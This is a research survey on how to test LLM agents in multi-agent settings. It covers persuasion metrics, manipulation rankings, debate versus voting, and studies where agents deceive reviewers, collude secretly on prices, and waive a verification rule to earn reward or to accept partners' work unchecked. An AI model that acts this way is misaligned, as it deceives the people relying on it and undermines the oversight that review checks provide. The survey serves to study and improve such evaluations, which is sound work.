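Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues (2025), in *Persuade Me if You Can*, had seven models take turns as influencer and target, and scored each model on how persuasive it was and how easily it was persuaded. The target first rates its agreement with a claim from 1 ("completely oppose") to 5 ("completely support"). The influencer then argues for the claim, whatever its own opinion, and the target gives a final rating at the end. The researchers used 961 claims about matters of opinion, such as whether shops should sell lab-grown meat, and 817 false answers to factual questions.

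A target that starts at 4 has less room to rise than one that starts at 2, so they divided each change by the room available. If $s_0$ is the first rating and $s_t$ the last, the normalised change is

$$
\begin{cases}
\dfrac{s_t - s_0}{5 - s_0} & \text{if } s_t \ge s_0 \text{ and } s_0 \ne 5,\\[2ex]
\dfrac{s_t - s_0}{s_0 - 1} & \text{otherwise.}
\end{cases}
$$

A target that moves from 2 to 4 scores $2/3$, and one that moves from 4 to 2 scores $-2/3$. A model's effectiveness is its average score as an influencer, and its susceptibility is its average score as a target. Because of the division, a target that goes from "support" to "completely support" scores 1, the same as one that goes from complete opposition to complete support. Experimenters should therefore also report how many targets switched sides. The formula compares a target with its own first answer, so it also counts any shift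 that asking the question twice would have produced without any influencer.

Models that are equally persuasive can differ in how easily they are persuaded. Bozdag and colleagues found that Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o were about equally effective at persuading, but GPT-4o was over 50% more resistant to misinformation. GPT-4o was also easier to persuade about opinions than about facts, so a single susceptibility score for a model can mislead. All the models they tested are now old, so *Persuade Me if You Can* is more useful today for its two scores than for its ranking.

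Other experiments also suggest that the target matters more than the influencer. *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that, in moral dilemmas, susceptibility varied far more between models than ability to persuade did. Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B changed their original choice in almost half of the ambiguous dilemmas, while the other models mostly kept theirs. Persuasion had almost no effect on any of the models when the right choice was clear. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) paired ten versions of seven models on academic questions. Weaker targets gave in more often, but replacing a weak influencer with a strong one made little difference. A company worried about a reviewing agent should therefore test that agent against several influencers before looking for the most dangerous one.

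### Rankings that do not carry over

A model's manipulation score depends heavily on the task, so one score per model is not enough. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, tested six models on 13,590 scenarios in six environments. Their definition of manipulation includes withholding or arranging information so that the target cannot make an informed decision, but excludes coercion. They ranked the models in each of the first five environments when the prompt explicitly permitted manipulation. The model that manipulated most in a debate manipulated least when selling a product. The average rank correlation between environments was 0.055, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings, 0 means unrelated rankings and $-1$ means reversed rankings.

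Part of this disagreement arises because the two tasks measured different things. The debate measured how far the manipulator shifted a jury, which depends on skill, while the sales task measured how many of a buyer's five questions the seller answered falsely or misleadingly, which depends on willingness. With only six models, a moderate link between two particular tasks could also easily go unnoticed, because chance alone typically moves the rank correlation between unrelated scores about 0.45 away from zero in either direction.

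The more informative result is what made models manipulate. In every environment, Zaman and colleagues varied the framing, which ranged from banning manipulation to permitting it; the incentive; and the difficulty, meaning how much the agent needed to manipulate to succeed. In a bargaining game, two agents each stated how much they valued some tokens and received shares in proportion, so both could gain by exaggerating. A penalty for exaggeration affected their honesty more than twice as much as the framing did. In the sales task, product quality mattered over three times as much as the framing. Sellers misled buyers mainly when an honest answer would lose the sale.

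From the first five environments, the researchers concluded that difficulty matters most when an agent can gain by distorting facts, and that framing or incentives matter most when it can gain by misrepresenting or misusing its own actions. They registered a prediction for the sixth environment, in which an agent sorts email under a hidden instruction to suppress one topic, and all six models behaved as predicted. The difference between the two groups of tasks was not statistically significant once the analysis accounted for the small number of environments ($p = 0.106$). Still, an experimenter who varies only the wording of the prompt could miss the factor that matters most in a given task.

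In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) found the same problem with a larger set of models. They ran nine published methods on the same fifteen models, with the same target and grader wherever a method needed one. The tasks ranged from persuading a simulated person to eat less meat to playing a con artist who asks for donations. The average rank correlation between the eight methods that gave repeatable results was 0.25. Most of this agreement came from the small models, which usually ranked near the bottom. Among the five most capable models, the average correlation was 0.00.

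Refusals explain some of the disagreement. Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five honest persuasion tasks and among the bottom two on all three manipulative ones, where it often declined. Dementaviciute and colleagues scored a refusal as zero. When they excluded refusals and empty replies instead, the average correlation rose to 0.34. Some models also refused without saying so. Asked to write a paragraph supporting a false claim, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. The paragraphs that did support the claim convinced the target 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. GPT-5.6 Sol may have written these mainly for the more plausible claims, which would inflate that rate. Even so, a low score on a manipulative task doesn't prove that a model lacks the ability. Reports on these tasks should give the refusal rate, the success rate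 over all runs and the success rate among genuine attempts.

### What thinking adds

Zhao and colleagues also tested how thinking, the reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer, affects both sides of an argument. In their factual experiments, the target first answers a multiple-choice question correctly, and the influencer then argues for a wrong option. The researchers recorded whether the target adopted that option, kept its own answer, or did something else. The third category matters because a target that drops the right answer for an unrelated one has become less reliable, even though the influencer failed to persuade it to choose the intended option.

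Thinking made influencers more persuasive only when the target could read it. Sending the thinking along with the argument raised the persuasion rate by 21 percentage points on average. When the influencer thought in private and sent only its conclusions, the results were mixed, and one model became 8.7 percentage points less persuasive. The researchers suggest that thinking about a wrong answer can introduce contradictions into the argument for it.

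They then replaced the thinking with other text to see what made it persuasive:

| What the influencer sent with its argument | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 46.3% |
| Its own thinking | 65.8% |
| Meaningless filler of the same length | 62.3% |
| Random words or fragments of the same length | 61.6% |
| Its conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| Another model's thinking on the same question | 32.4% |

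Sending filler worked almost as well as sending thinking, and repetition worked better, so most of the apparent effect of thinking came from length. Content still had some effect, because thinking that did not match the argument worked less well than sending none. Experimenters comparing influencers should check message length, since a model may seem more persuasive only because it writes more.

Target models that thought before answering were harder to persuade. Their persuasion rate was 3.4 percentage points lower when the influencer's thinking was hidden from them and 10.4 points lower when they were shown it. But in these factual experiments the target always started out right and the influencer was always wrong, so the results can't show whether thinking made targets better at spotting bad arguments or just more stubborn.

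### Influence passed along a network

In a network, other agents may repeat an influencer's message, so the target may hear the same claim from several agents. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* covers 4,400 runs on 55 policy statements, with four models and five networks. The researchers recorded whether each agent saw a persuader's post directly or through another agent that had not been told to persuade anyone. They then estimated the change in the agent's stance in that round, on a scale from 0 to 1, associated with each additional exposure.

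When two persuaders argued opposite sides, each post an agent saw directly from a persuader was associated with a shift of 0.003 to 0.007 towards that persuader's position. Agents saw about 50 such posts from each side over ten rounds, so the estimated shifts add up to 0.16 to 0.32. Posts relayed by other agents had a smaller association. For the persuader who opposed the statement, it added up to 0.015 to 0.053, in the same direction in all four models. For the persuader who supported the statement, the association was significant and in the expected direction in only two models. In Gemini 2.5 Pro, one relayed post from the opposing side was associated with about as large a shift as one direct post. Monitoring only the agents instructed to persuade would miss the influence of relayed posts.

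These are associations, because nobody assigned the exposures at random. An agent's place in the network determined both what it saw and the stance it started with, so agents close to a persuader differed from the others before the first post. With only one persuader, many agents moved towards it, but the number of exposures hardly predicted which ones moved or when. To test whether relays cause shifts, an experimenter could block a random half of them and compare the intended recipients of the blocked relays with the agents that received the rest. A few runs without a persuader would show how far agents drift from their assigned stances.

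With one persuader, the agents generally moved away from the stance the model takes when asked without any context, but with two competing persuaders they finished much closer to it. Tests with a single persuader may therefore exaggerate how far a model would move when it hears both sides. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which concerns models that decide legal cases, notes that earlier studies mostly involve two parties, without a third to argue the other side.

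The agents' messages gave little sign of this. By the second or third round, 94% of the targets' messages used the same kind of appeal as an earlier post by a persuader, such as an appeal to what others do. Yet only 0.18% stated a reversal of view, and 12.4% stated a softer change. An LLM grader that reads only the posts would therefore find much imitation but little change of mind. The persuaders also didn't always follow their own plans, and only 73% of the kinds of appeal in a plan appeared in the post that followed.

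### When a target should yield

Most of these experiments are open to the objection that an agent that changes its mind may be right to do so. An agent that nobody can move is useless as a reviewer, and if a colleague points out that B has misread the painting's file, B ought to reconsider. Bozdag and colleagues agree that models must resist harmful influence and remain open to good reasons, but their susceptibility score treats both kinds of movement alike. The review settings of Smith and colleagues contain only requests that should be refused, so a reviewer that refused everything would get a perfect result.

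The remedy is to test the target with both corrective and misleading persuasion, as Tan, Chin and colleagues did in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, using questions of knowledge and of safety. Under sustained misleading persuasion, GPT-4o's accuracy on a test of academic knowledge was only 27%. Testing corrective persuasion as well shows whether a model that does better under misleading persuasion has learned to tell good arguments from bad ones or has stopped changing its answers whatever the argument.

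An experimenter can report two rates. Let $Y_c$ be the share of cases in which a target with a wrong answer adopts the right one after a correct argument, which is warranted yielding. Let $Y_m$ be the share in which a target with a right answer gives it up after a misleading argument. The difference $Y_c - Y_m$ measures how well the target tells the two apart. Three invented targets show why it matters:

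| Target | Yields to correct arguments ($Y_c$) | Yields to misleading arguments ($Y_m$) | Average yielding | $Y_c - Y_m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credulous | 90% | 70% | 80% | 20 pp |
| Discerning | 60% | 10% | 35% | 50 pp |
| Immovable | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 pp |

A target that never changes its answer would rank first on a test that used only misleading arguments. It ranks last, tied with a target that yields to every argument, when the score is the difference between how often a target yields to sound arguments and how often it yields to misleading ones.

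The best target for a particular job also depends on what it will meet there. If a share $q$ of the arguments it receives are misleading, it ends up with the right answer in a share

$$(1-q)\,Y_c + q\,(1-Y_m)$$

of cases. The credulous target does better than the discerning one when fewer than a third of the arguments are misleading, and worse when more than a third are. This treats both errors as equally costly. A reviewer of security flaws should give more weight to resistance, because approving a dangerous flaw usually costs more than delaying a sound program. The experimenter should publish both rates so that readers can apply their own weights.

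The two rates are hard to compare fairly because a target tends to be wrong on hard questions and right on easy ones, so the correct arguments and the misleading ones would concern different questions. The museum scenario suggests a way to avoid this. Agent A sends B the same message in every run, claiming that the director granted an exception. In half of the runs the painting's file contains the exception, and B should approve the loan. In the other half the file lists "none", and B should refuse. Because the messages are identical, any difference in approval beyond chance must come from B's use of the file. If B approves 80% of the time in both halves, it is not checking the claim against the file. An experimenter who ran only one version would miss this, because B would seem gullible when the claim was false and open to evidence when it was true.

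Even when a question of policy or taste has no right answer, a target can change its mind for a bad reason, such as the length of a message. To test for this, the experimenter can replace an argument with filler of the same length, as Zhao and colleagues did, and count any movement that remains as unwarranted. The experimenter can also repeat the runs with the influencer arguing for the opposite side, to find targets that agree with whoever speaks to them. Research directions differ in how well they work, so in a research setting one arm could give the influencer a direction that produces better results. The target should move towards it more often than towards a worse direction that the influencer promotes just as hard.

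## Testing for deception and collusion that nobody asked for

When Smith and colleagues told an agent to deceive a reviewer and it did, they learned that the model can deceive. They learned little about whether it would do so unasked, because developers train these models to follow instructions. To measure inclination, an experimenter has to remove the order to lie, and then the other reasons an agent might have for lying. In the museum scenario, the steps could look like this:

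| Set-up | What the experimenter tells agent A | What an invented exception would show |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Get the loan approved, with false claims if necessary | A is able to deceive |
| Role or game | You are a ruthless exhibitions manager | A lies when its part seems to call for it |
| Incentive | You earn 10 points if B approves | A lies when lying pays |
| No incentive | Pass on the request; you earn nothing either way | A lies for no visible reason, or made a mistake |

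Smith and colleagues' neutral baseline corresponds to the bottom row. An experimenter needs to know how often models make false claims in that condition before treating false claims in the other rows as lies.

In those other rows, an agent may have misread a rule, in which case clearer wording should stop the behavior. It may instead have been playing its role, in which case a different role should stop it, or pursuing the reward, in which case removing the reward should. The same tests apply to collusion, which *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* defines as "secretive cooperation that harms another party".

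### Roles and games

In *CONSCIENTIA*, Sinha, Das and colleagues (2026) assigned some agents in a simulated New York to deceive others, though they present the work as a study of emergent deception. The 150 Blue agents had to reach a destination without passing a billboard, and the 100 Red agents had to talk them into taking routes with billboards. Each agent's type was hidden from the others. All the agents ran on a small model, Qwen3-4B, which the researchers retrained ten times on records of the previous simulation. Because the Red agents lied under instruction, we learn more from the study about how Blue agents decide whom to trust.

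Blue agents immediately refused more than 90% of Red suggestions to visit a billboard. Yet even in the safest round, 70.7% of Blue agents passed one at some point. Sinha and colleagues conclude that manipulation works after a delay. Among Blue agents that first rejected a malicious suggestion, 84.6% later gave in. After one contact with a Red agent, 56.6% ended up at a billboard, compared with 94.8% after several.

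These figures probably overstate the manipulation. The measure counts every visit to a billboard, whoever suggested it, and an agent that wanders for longer both meets more Red agents and passes more billboards. A control run in the same city, with neutral agents in place of the Red ones, would show how often Blue agents pass a billboard by accident. Three LLM graders scored how far each agent had resisted distraction, but they agreed too little to resolve the question (0.20, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). To find out whether Red agents are inclined to deceive, an experimenter could reward them for each visit and remove the instruction to manipulate.

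Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues (2024), in *I Want to Break Free!*, left out more of the instruction. One agent played a prison guard and the other a prisoner who wanted either an extra hour in the yard or to escape. In some runs the prompt made the guard abusive or respectful and the prisoner rebellious or peaceful; in others it specified neither personality. A classifier then marked each message as toxic or not. Two of the five models failed in most conversations, for instance by swapping roles, so the results come from Llama 3, Command-r and Orca 2.

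Compared with a guard with no assigned personality, an abusive guard raised the share of toxic messages by 25 percentage points and a respectful one lowered it by 12. Some messages were therefore toxic even when the guard had no assigned personality. A later version of the study, *Persuasion and Anti-social Ability of LLMs*, added GPT-4.1 and again found antisocial conduct when no agent was prompted to have a negative personality.

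"Role alone" is not quite accurate, because the blank guard's prompt also described the prison and gave the guard the goal of maintaining order and control. The guard does not seem to have pursued that goal, though. It should then have been harsher with a prisoner who wanted to escape than with one who wanted more yard time, but toxicity differed by less than 2 percentage points. One agent's toxicity also rarely predicted the other's next message, and toxicity usually stayed level or peaked early in the conversation. The model seems to have been acting out a prison guard as its training text portrays them.

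A control experiment would keep the guard's powers but change the role. For example, one model could play a librarian who sets the closing time, and the other a reader who wants another hour. The toxic messages should disappear if the prison setting produced them and persist if the unequal power did.

A game can also make misconduct look like a legitimate move. In *Voluntary Collusion in Competing LLM Agents with Secret Tools*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents tools for secret collusion and described the tools as unfair and harmful to others. The agents used them whenever this brought an advantage, and they are very unlikely to have misunderstood what the tools were for. In one of the two games, Liar's Bar, players are supposed to deceive, so a secret tool may seem part of the game. The result from the other game, Cleanup, is stronger evidence because its players manage a shared resource.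 A further run could keep the tool and its advantage but add a rule against using it.

### Matching prices

A market gives agents an incentive to collude without assigning them a role that requires dishonesty. In the August 2026 study, Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a Bertrand game, where sellers of the same product set prices and buyers go to the cheapest. All the agents paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 the agents had agreed on price floors.

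Anthropic then removed all direct communication between the agents. They still matched one another's prices to the penny, using a public board of listings. Anthropic calls this collusion too, but the evidence is weaker.

The agents with a private channel had an agreement, because they stated a plan to one another. An auditor then has to check the prices to see whether the agents followed it. *Colosseum* (2026) argues that an audit must find a collusive action and not just talk about one. Transcripts alone can mislead on this point. In *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the model o3 read the logs of auction games and scored them for illegality. The share of games that scored at least 7 out of 10 ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. Some of that range may reflect how openly the models discussed their plans, and o3 also graded its own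 games.

Without an agreement, matching prices are weak evidence of collusion, because fierce competition also leads sellers with the same costs to identical prices, just above cost. Anthropic does not report the number of runs or, more importantly, how far the matched prices were above the wholesale price.

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) shows how easily matching prices can be mistaken for collusion. In a small pilot, five sellers matched one another's asking prices every hour in all five sessions of an auction. Yet in four of those sessions the goods traded at between \$86.68 and \$90.50, near the competitive price of \$90. Sellers with no memory of earlier trading also matched one another's prices after reading the public record.

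Even prices well above cost do not prove an agreement. In parallel pricing, which economists also call tacit collusion, each seller keeps its price high because it expects the others to retaliate against a cut. Suppose $n$ sellers share a profit of $\pi$ per round equally. A seller that undercuts takes almost all of $\pi$ once, and earns nothing afterwards if the others drop to cost. If each round counts $\delta$ times as much as the one before, keeping the price high pays when

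$$\frac{\pi}{n(1-\delta)} \ge \pi, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \delta \ge 1 - \frac{1}{n}.$$

$\delta$ must be at least 0.67 with three sellers and at least 0.875 with eight. Sellers that value later rounds this much can keep prices high without exchanging messages, as long as they can see one another's prices.

There is a duller explanation. Copies of one model may pick the same price without reacting to each other at all, just as 18 of 30 agents in another of Anthropic's experiments gave a branch of their code the identical name. The prompt can also suggest a price. In a pricing pilot by Cahyono, new sellers opened near the price ceiling that the prompt had shown them, which was higher than even a monopolist would have charged. An experimenter can separate these explanations by changing the market from the start:

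| Change to the market | If sellers rely on an agreement | If sellers price in parallel | If copies simply choose alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove private messages | High prices become rarer | High prices remain | High prices remain |
| Hide rivals' prices | The agreed price may hold, but sellers cannot check it | High prices become rarer | High prices remain |
| Script one seller to undercut | Sellers may protest or retaliate | Sellers cut their prices, then raise them again | Sellers carry on as before |

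Anthropic made the change in the top row and found that the agents could match prices without messages. Hiding the listings board as well would show whether they were responding to one another. A further check would be to run the market with sellers that run on different models and have different costs, because they would be less likely than copies of one model to arrive at the same price independently.

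### A rule that conflicts with the reward

Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Emergent Collusion in Long-Horizon LLM Agent Interaction*, gave agents an incentive to break an explicit rule. In each of ten episodes, two agents did separate tasks, such as testing a program or querying a database, and then each accepted or rejected the other's work. The rule allowed them to accept work only after receiving its complete log. According to the Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita, the logs averaged 5,289 characters, but the agents could exchange at most 1,000 per episode. They could therefore follow the rule only by rejecting each other's work.

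The reward favoured acceptance. Both agents received 10 points for each verdict that matched the true quality of the work. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) reran the experiment in *PROVE* and calculated the average reward for each verdict. If the partner's work is correct with probability $p$, accepting earns $10p$ points on average and rejecting earns $10(1-p)$. In their runs $p$ was about 0.87, so accepting was worth 8.7 points and rejecting 1.3. After most episodes, an agent that had followed the rule was told that its verdict was wrong. The pressure to accept grows as models improve, because better work makes the rule produce more wrong verdicts.

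Shi and colleagues call an episode collusive when both agents accept without the log. Rzeczpospolita reports that this happened at least once in 94% of sequences across ten models, and in 66% of all episodes. It became the normal practice in 79% of sequences. Rates varied widely between models. Luo and colleagues calculate that, on ten of the fifty sequences, Gemma 4 31B colluded in 14% of episodes and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 85%. Greater capability did not prevent collusion, since Claude Opus 4.6 solved the most tasks and colluded in 82% of episodes.

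Rzeczpospolita describes three ways in which collusion began. In 90% of its sequences, Gemini 3.7 Flash openly agreed with its partner that both would accept. With GPT-5.6 Luna, collusion more often began through imitation. In 62.5% of cases, one agent accepted first and earned the points, and the other then followed. With Claude Opus 4.6, both agents decided in parallel, without discussion, to ignore the rule in 68% of cases. Cahyono's summary of the study mentions only two routes, an explicit agreement and one agent privately relaxing the rule, so imitation and parallel choice may be less distinct than these percentages suggest.

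Only the open agreements clearly involve cooperation. An agent that concludes by itself that the rule is unworkable would accept regardless of what its partner did, and there is good evidence that many agents did this. Luo and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3.6-27B to follow the rule and paired it with an untrained copy. The trained copy almost always rejected, but the untrained one still accepted without the log in 69.0% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% when its partner was also untrained. For this model, most of what the study counts as collusion seems to be a habit that each agent acquires separately.

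### Misreading, reward or feedback

The agents seem to have understood the rule, since the untrained Qwen model never accepted without the log in the first episode. Luo and colleagues also tried a more explicit wording, which stated that an excerpt or description of the log was not enough. The model still colluded in 51.7% of episodes, compared with 43.3% over the same number of episodes with the original wording.

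In the runs by Shi and colleagues, 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 agents wrote a private note relaxing the rule before they first accepted without the log. When an agent that had been rejecting wrote such a note, it accepted on its next verdict 63.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% after other notes. The violations developed over several episodes of feedback, whereas a misunderstanding could have caused them from the start.

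Pursuit of the reward seems to explain the collusion better. Cahyono ran a simplified version of the game with GPT-6 Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and included 15 pairs per model that never received a reward. None of these pairs colluded in any of their ten episodes. This control, listed at the bottom of the table of set-ups, seems decisive at first sight.

However, these runs removed the feedback along with the points. The agents no longer learned whether their verdicts were right, so they could not discover that the rule kept producing wrong ones. Agents may break the rule to earn points, or to reach correct verdicts that the rule prevents.

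When Shi and colleagues rewarded agents for accepting work regardless of its quality, collusion by Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 72% to zero, according to Rzeczpospolita. This suggests that accuracy plays a part in collusion, because an agent pursuing only points should have accepted every time. The newspaper concludes that the models broke the rule only when they could justify it by the higher goal of judging correctly. Alternatively, a reward for approval may look so much like a bribe that it makes the model cautious. The reported result also covers only one model.

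The experiment lacks a control run in which agents learn after each episode whether their verdict was right but earn no points. A second run could award points for correct verdicts but announce them only after the last episode. If agents colluded only in the first run, that would mean they bend the rule to be accurate. Collusion in the second would mean that the prospect of a reward is enough to cause it.

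The reward is not needed to keep collusion going, whatever starts it. Cahyono waited until each pair had colluded twice and then announced that rewards had ended. Over the next five episodes, GPT-6 Luna pairs colluded 56% of the time, Gemini pairs 97% and DeepSeek pairs 100%. In another arm, agents lost 10 points for each acceptance without the log. With this penalty, if partners are right 87% of the time, accepting loses 1.3 points on average, while rejecting gains 1.3. Collusion continued in 66% to 100% of episodes, although the agents had only four episodes to notice the unexplained penalty.

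Erasing both agents' memory when the reward stopped ended collusion in all three models. An experimenter who wants to measure behaviour without an incentive therefore needs to start with fresh agents, because agents whose reward is switched off halfway through a run still act on what they learned while it was on.

The behaviour was also narrower than the word "collusion" suggests. In a smaller test of GPT-6 Luna, Cahyono had an auditor ask colluding agents whether the full log had arrived, and the partner stood to lose if it had not. All 60 answers were truthful. The colluding agents had waived a rule that they could not satisfy. When complete logs could get through, agents from the three models went back to checking and accepted deliberately faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases.

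The habit can still do harm. In Luo and colleagues' runs with the message limit, the untrained Qwen model approved incorrect work in 10.5% of its verdicts. The impossible rule does not fully explain the habit, because the same model still accepted work without a complete log in 47.5% of its verdicts when the channel could carry full logs from the start. The figure was 35.0% under a looser check that ignored differences in formatting. Cahyono's test with faulty work shows that agents use a log when they have it, but not that they insist on getting one.

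Experimenters can also vary the strength of the incentive, which gives more information than switching it on and off. In *LH-DECEPTION*, one agent carried out a long series of tasks for a supervisor agent while events put it under varying pressure. Across 11 models, deception became more frequent as the pressure rose. In the game by Shi and colleagues, an experimenter could plant errors in the work so that partners were right only 40% of the time. Accepting would then earn 4 points on average and rejecting 6. Agents that respond to the reward or to accurate feedback should keep rejecting, while agents that find the rule impractical should start accepting anyway.

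## Disputes about facts: when discussion corrects an error and when it spreads one

An agent that approves its partner's work without checking it lets errors through. Multi-agent debate is supposed to catch these errors because each agent reads the others' answers and can object, but it can also spread an error from one agent to the rest. To find out which happens more often, experimenters need to use questions with known answers and track each agent's answer from round to round.

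### The procedure and its four transitions

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li followed the usual procedure with five copies of a model. Each copy first answered separately, then received its own response and the others', with an instruction to use them "carefully as additional advice" in revising its answer. All the copies replied at once, so in each round they were responding to the previous round's answers. After two to five rounds, the most frequent answer became the group's answer.

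From one round to the next, an agent's answer can go from wrong to right (a correction), go from right to wrong (a subversion), stay right or stay wrong. Suppose three agents answer five yes-or-no questions about the museum's loans, and then discuss them until they agree on every one:

| Question | Agents right before | Agents right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Stayed right | Stayed wrong |
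|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 10 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

During the discussion, the number of questions on which the agents agreed unanimously rose from one to five, but the share of right answers fell from 67% to 40%. A majority vote before the discussion would have been right on four questions, while the agreed answers were right on two. Measuring only agreement would make the discussion look like a complete success.

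Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right before a round, $c$ the share of wrong answers that the round corrects, and $s$ the share of right answers that it subverts. Afterwards the share of right answers is

$$a' = a(1-s) + (1-a)\,c,$$

which is an improvement only if $c/s > a/(1-a)$. Agents that start at 70% must correct their wrong answers at more than 2.3 times the rate at which they subvert right ones. At 90% the ratio is 9. Discussion therefore becomes more dangerous as agents get better, simply because they have more right answers to lose.

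The experimenter should record each agent's answers as well as whether they were right, because in a multiple-choice test an agent can switch from one wrong option to another and still count as "stayed wrong". The same counts from agents that revise their answers without reading any other agent's serve as the baseline.

### What discussion has to beat

The bar is the 78.4% that three independent agents reach by voting when each is right 70% of the time. All three are right on 34.3% of questions, two on 44.1%, one on 18.9% and none on 2.7%. Discussion can hardly improve on the vote except where a lone right agent wins over the other two. It does harm where a lone wrong agent does. If the first happens with probability $r$ and the second with probability $s$, and unanimous groups keep their answers, the group is right in a share

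$$0.784 + 0.189\,r - 0.441\,s$$

of cases. A lone right agent has to prevail more than 2.3 times as often as a lone wrong one before the discussion is worth having.

The average accuracy of the individual agents can hide this. If the dissenting agent always adopts the majority's answer, each agent's accuracy rises from 70% to 78.4%, but a vote without discussion would have produced the same answers. An experimenter who compares the agents' accuracy before and after the debate would wrongly attribute the gain of about 8 percentage points to the discussion.

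Voting also has a weakness, because it magnifies whichever answer is most common. If three agents are each right 40% of the time on a yes-or-no question, their majority vote is right only 35.2% of the time. Discussion has the most to offer on questions like these, but most of the participants start out wrong on them.

*Debate or Vote* compares both methods on seven tests, from arithmetic to medical knowledge, with five agents in each group. In the debates below, every agent read all the others:

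| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Debate, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Debate, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |

For Qwen, the vote's higher average comes entirely from the two mathematical tests. On arithmetic, the vote got 99 of 100 questions right, while the same agents got 67 right after five rounds of debate, fewer than a single agent gets right. On the other five tests, two rounds of debate averaged 70.3% and the vote 69.1%, a small gap for tests of 126 to 300 questions. Llama's vote was ahead on both kinds of test. With a larger Qwen model (32 billion parameters), voting and the best debates scored almost the same on the two tests the researchers tried.

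Studies with favourable results for debate often lack this comparison. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), pairs of different models exchanged feedback once, and each model then did better than it had alone in 19 of 21 settings. The average gain was about 7%. Two agents cannot form a majority when they disagree, so the fair comparison would be a judge that picks between their first answers before any discussion, but the study used its judge after the exchange.

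### Why identical agents may gain nothing on average

*Debate or Vote* explains its results by modeling an agent's belief in the right answer during debate as a martingale, a random process whose expected next value equals its present value. A gambler's money in a fair game is another example, because it goes up and down but isn't expected to grow.

An agent's belief can be modelled as an urn holding 7 balls for the right answer and 3 for the wrong one. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back, so it is right 70% of the time. Three agents with identical urns each announce an answer, and each then adds a matching ball to its urn for every answer announced, including its own. On average 2.1 of the three answers are right, so the expected share of right balls stays at $(7+2.1)/(10+3) = 0.7$. In a single debate all three agents may announce the wrong answer and become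 more likely to repeat it, but over many debates shifts towards the right answer balance this out.

More generally, suppose an agent's urn holds $W$ balls, a share $p_t$ of them right, and it reads $n$ answers from agents whose average belief in the right answer is $\bar p_t$. Its expected belief after the round is

$$E[p_{t+1}] = \frac{W p_t + n\,\bar p_t}{W + n},$$

and this equals $p_t$ whenever $\bar p_t = p_t$.

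The result depends on three assumptions. Agents must hold the same belief, on average, as the agents they read, which is true of identical copies that all read one another. They must give every answer equal weight, regardless of who gave it or the reasons for it. And only the answers may change their beliefs, so reconsidering the question has no effect. The researchers also found that the average accuracy of their five agents stayed roughly flat from round to round. This fits the model, but it would also happen if agents hardly ever changed their answers. Researchers could distinguish these cases using the four transition counts.

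Discussion can leave each agent's accuracy unchanged and still make the group less accurate than a vote would. Suppose that three agents always argue until they agree and that each is equally likely to win the argument. They then reach the right answer with probability $0.343 + \tfrac{2}{3}(0.441) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.189) = 0.7$, the same as a single agent. The group loses the 8.4 points that a vote would have gained, because once the agents agree, they no longer make independent errors for the vote to cancel. In the arithmetic experiment, the group scored below a single agent, so the discussion there probably introduced more errors than it corrected.

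### Counting answers and weighing reasons

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, use a different model and reach the opposite conclusion. In their model, each agent interprets the question through some underlying concept, and one concept is true. An agent treats every response it reads as evidence about which concept is true and updates its belief by Bayes' rule. Since the evidence includes the reasoning, one strong response can outweigh several weak ones.

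For example, suppose an agent considers two readings of a loan policy equally likely. Two peers support the wrong reading, each with an independent argument that would be 1.5 times as likely to come up if that reading were correct. A third peer quotes a clause that would be five times as likely to come up if the other reading were correct. The odds are now $5/(1.5 \times 1.5) \approx 2.2$ to 1 in favour of the right reading, although more peers supported the wrong one. In the urn model, the agent would have added two balls for the wrong reading and one for the right reading.

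Hu and colleagues use this model to prove that debate is more accurate than a vote on the first answers. The proof requires at least one first response that fits the true concept better than any other. It also assumes that the responses are independent of one another once the concept is fixed. They acknowledge that this independence fails when agents copy each other or share strong biases. From the second round onwards, agents have read each other's work by design. If four peers in the example made the weak argument, its combined weight would be $1.5^4 \approx 5.1$, just enough to outweigh the quoted clause. That would be reasonable if the four had found the argument separately, but if three of them had repeated it after the first, the agent would be counting one argument four times.

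The two results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about what an agent does with a message. In practice, the effect of discussion depends on whether the reasons models write help other models tell right answers from wrong ones. Hu and colleagues report that debate beat majority voting when they used models to judge other models' work. An experimenter can test whether reasons help on a given task by running two arms, one in which agents see only each other's final answers and one in which they also see the reasons. If corrections outpace subversions only in the second arm, the reasons account for the improvement.

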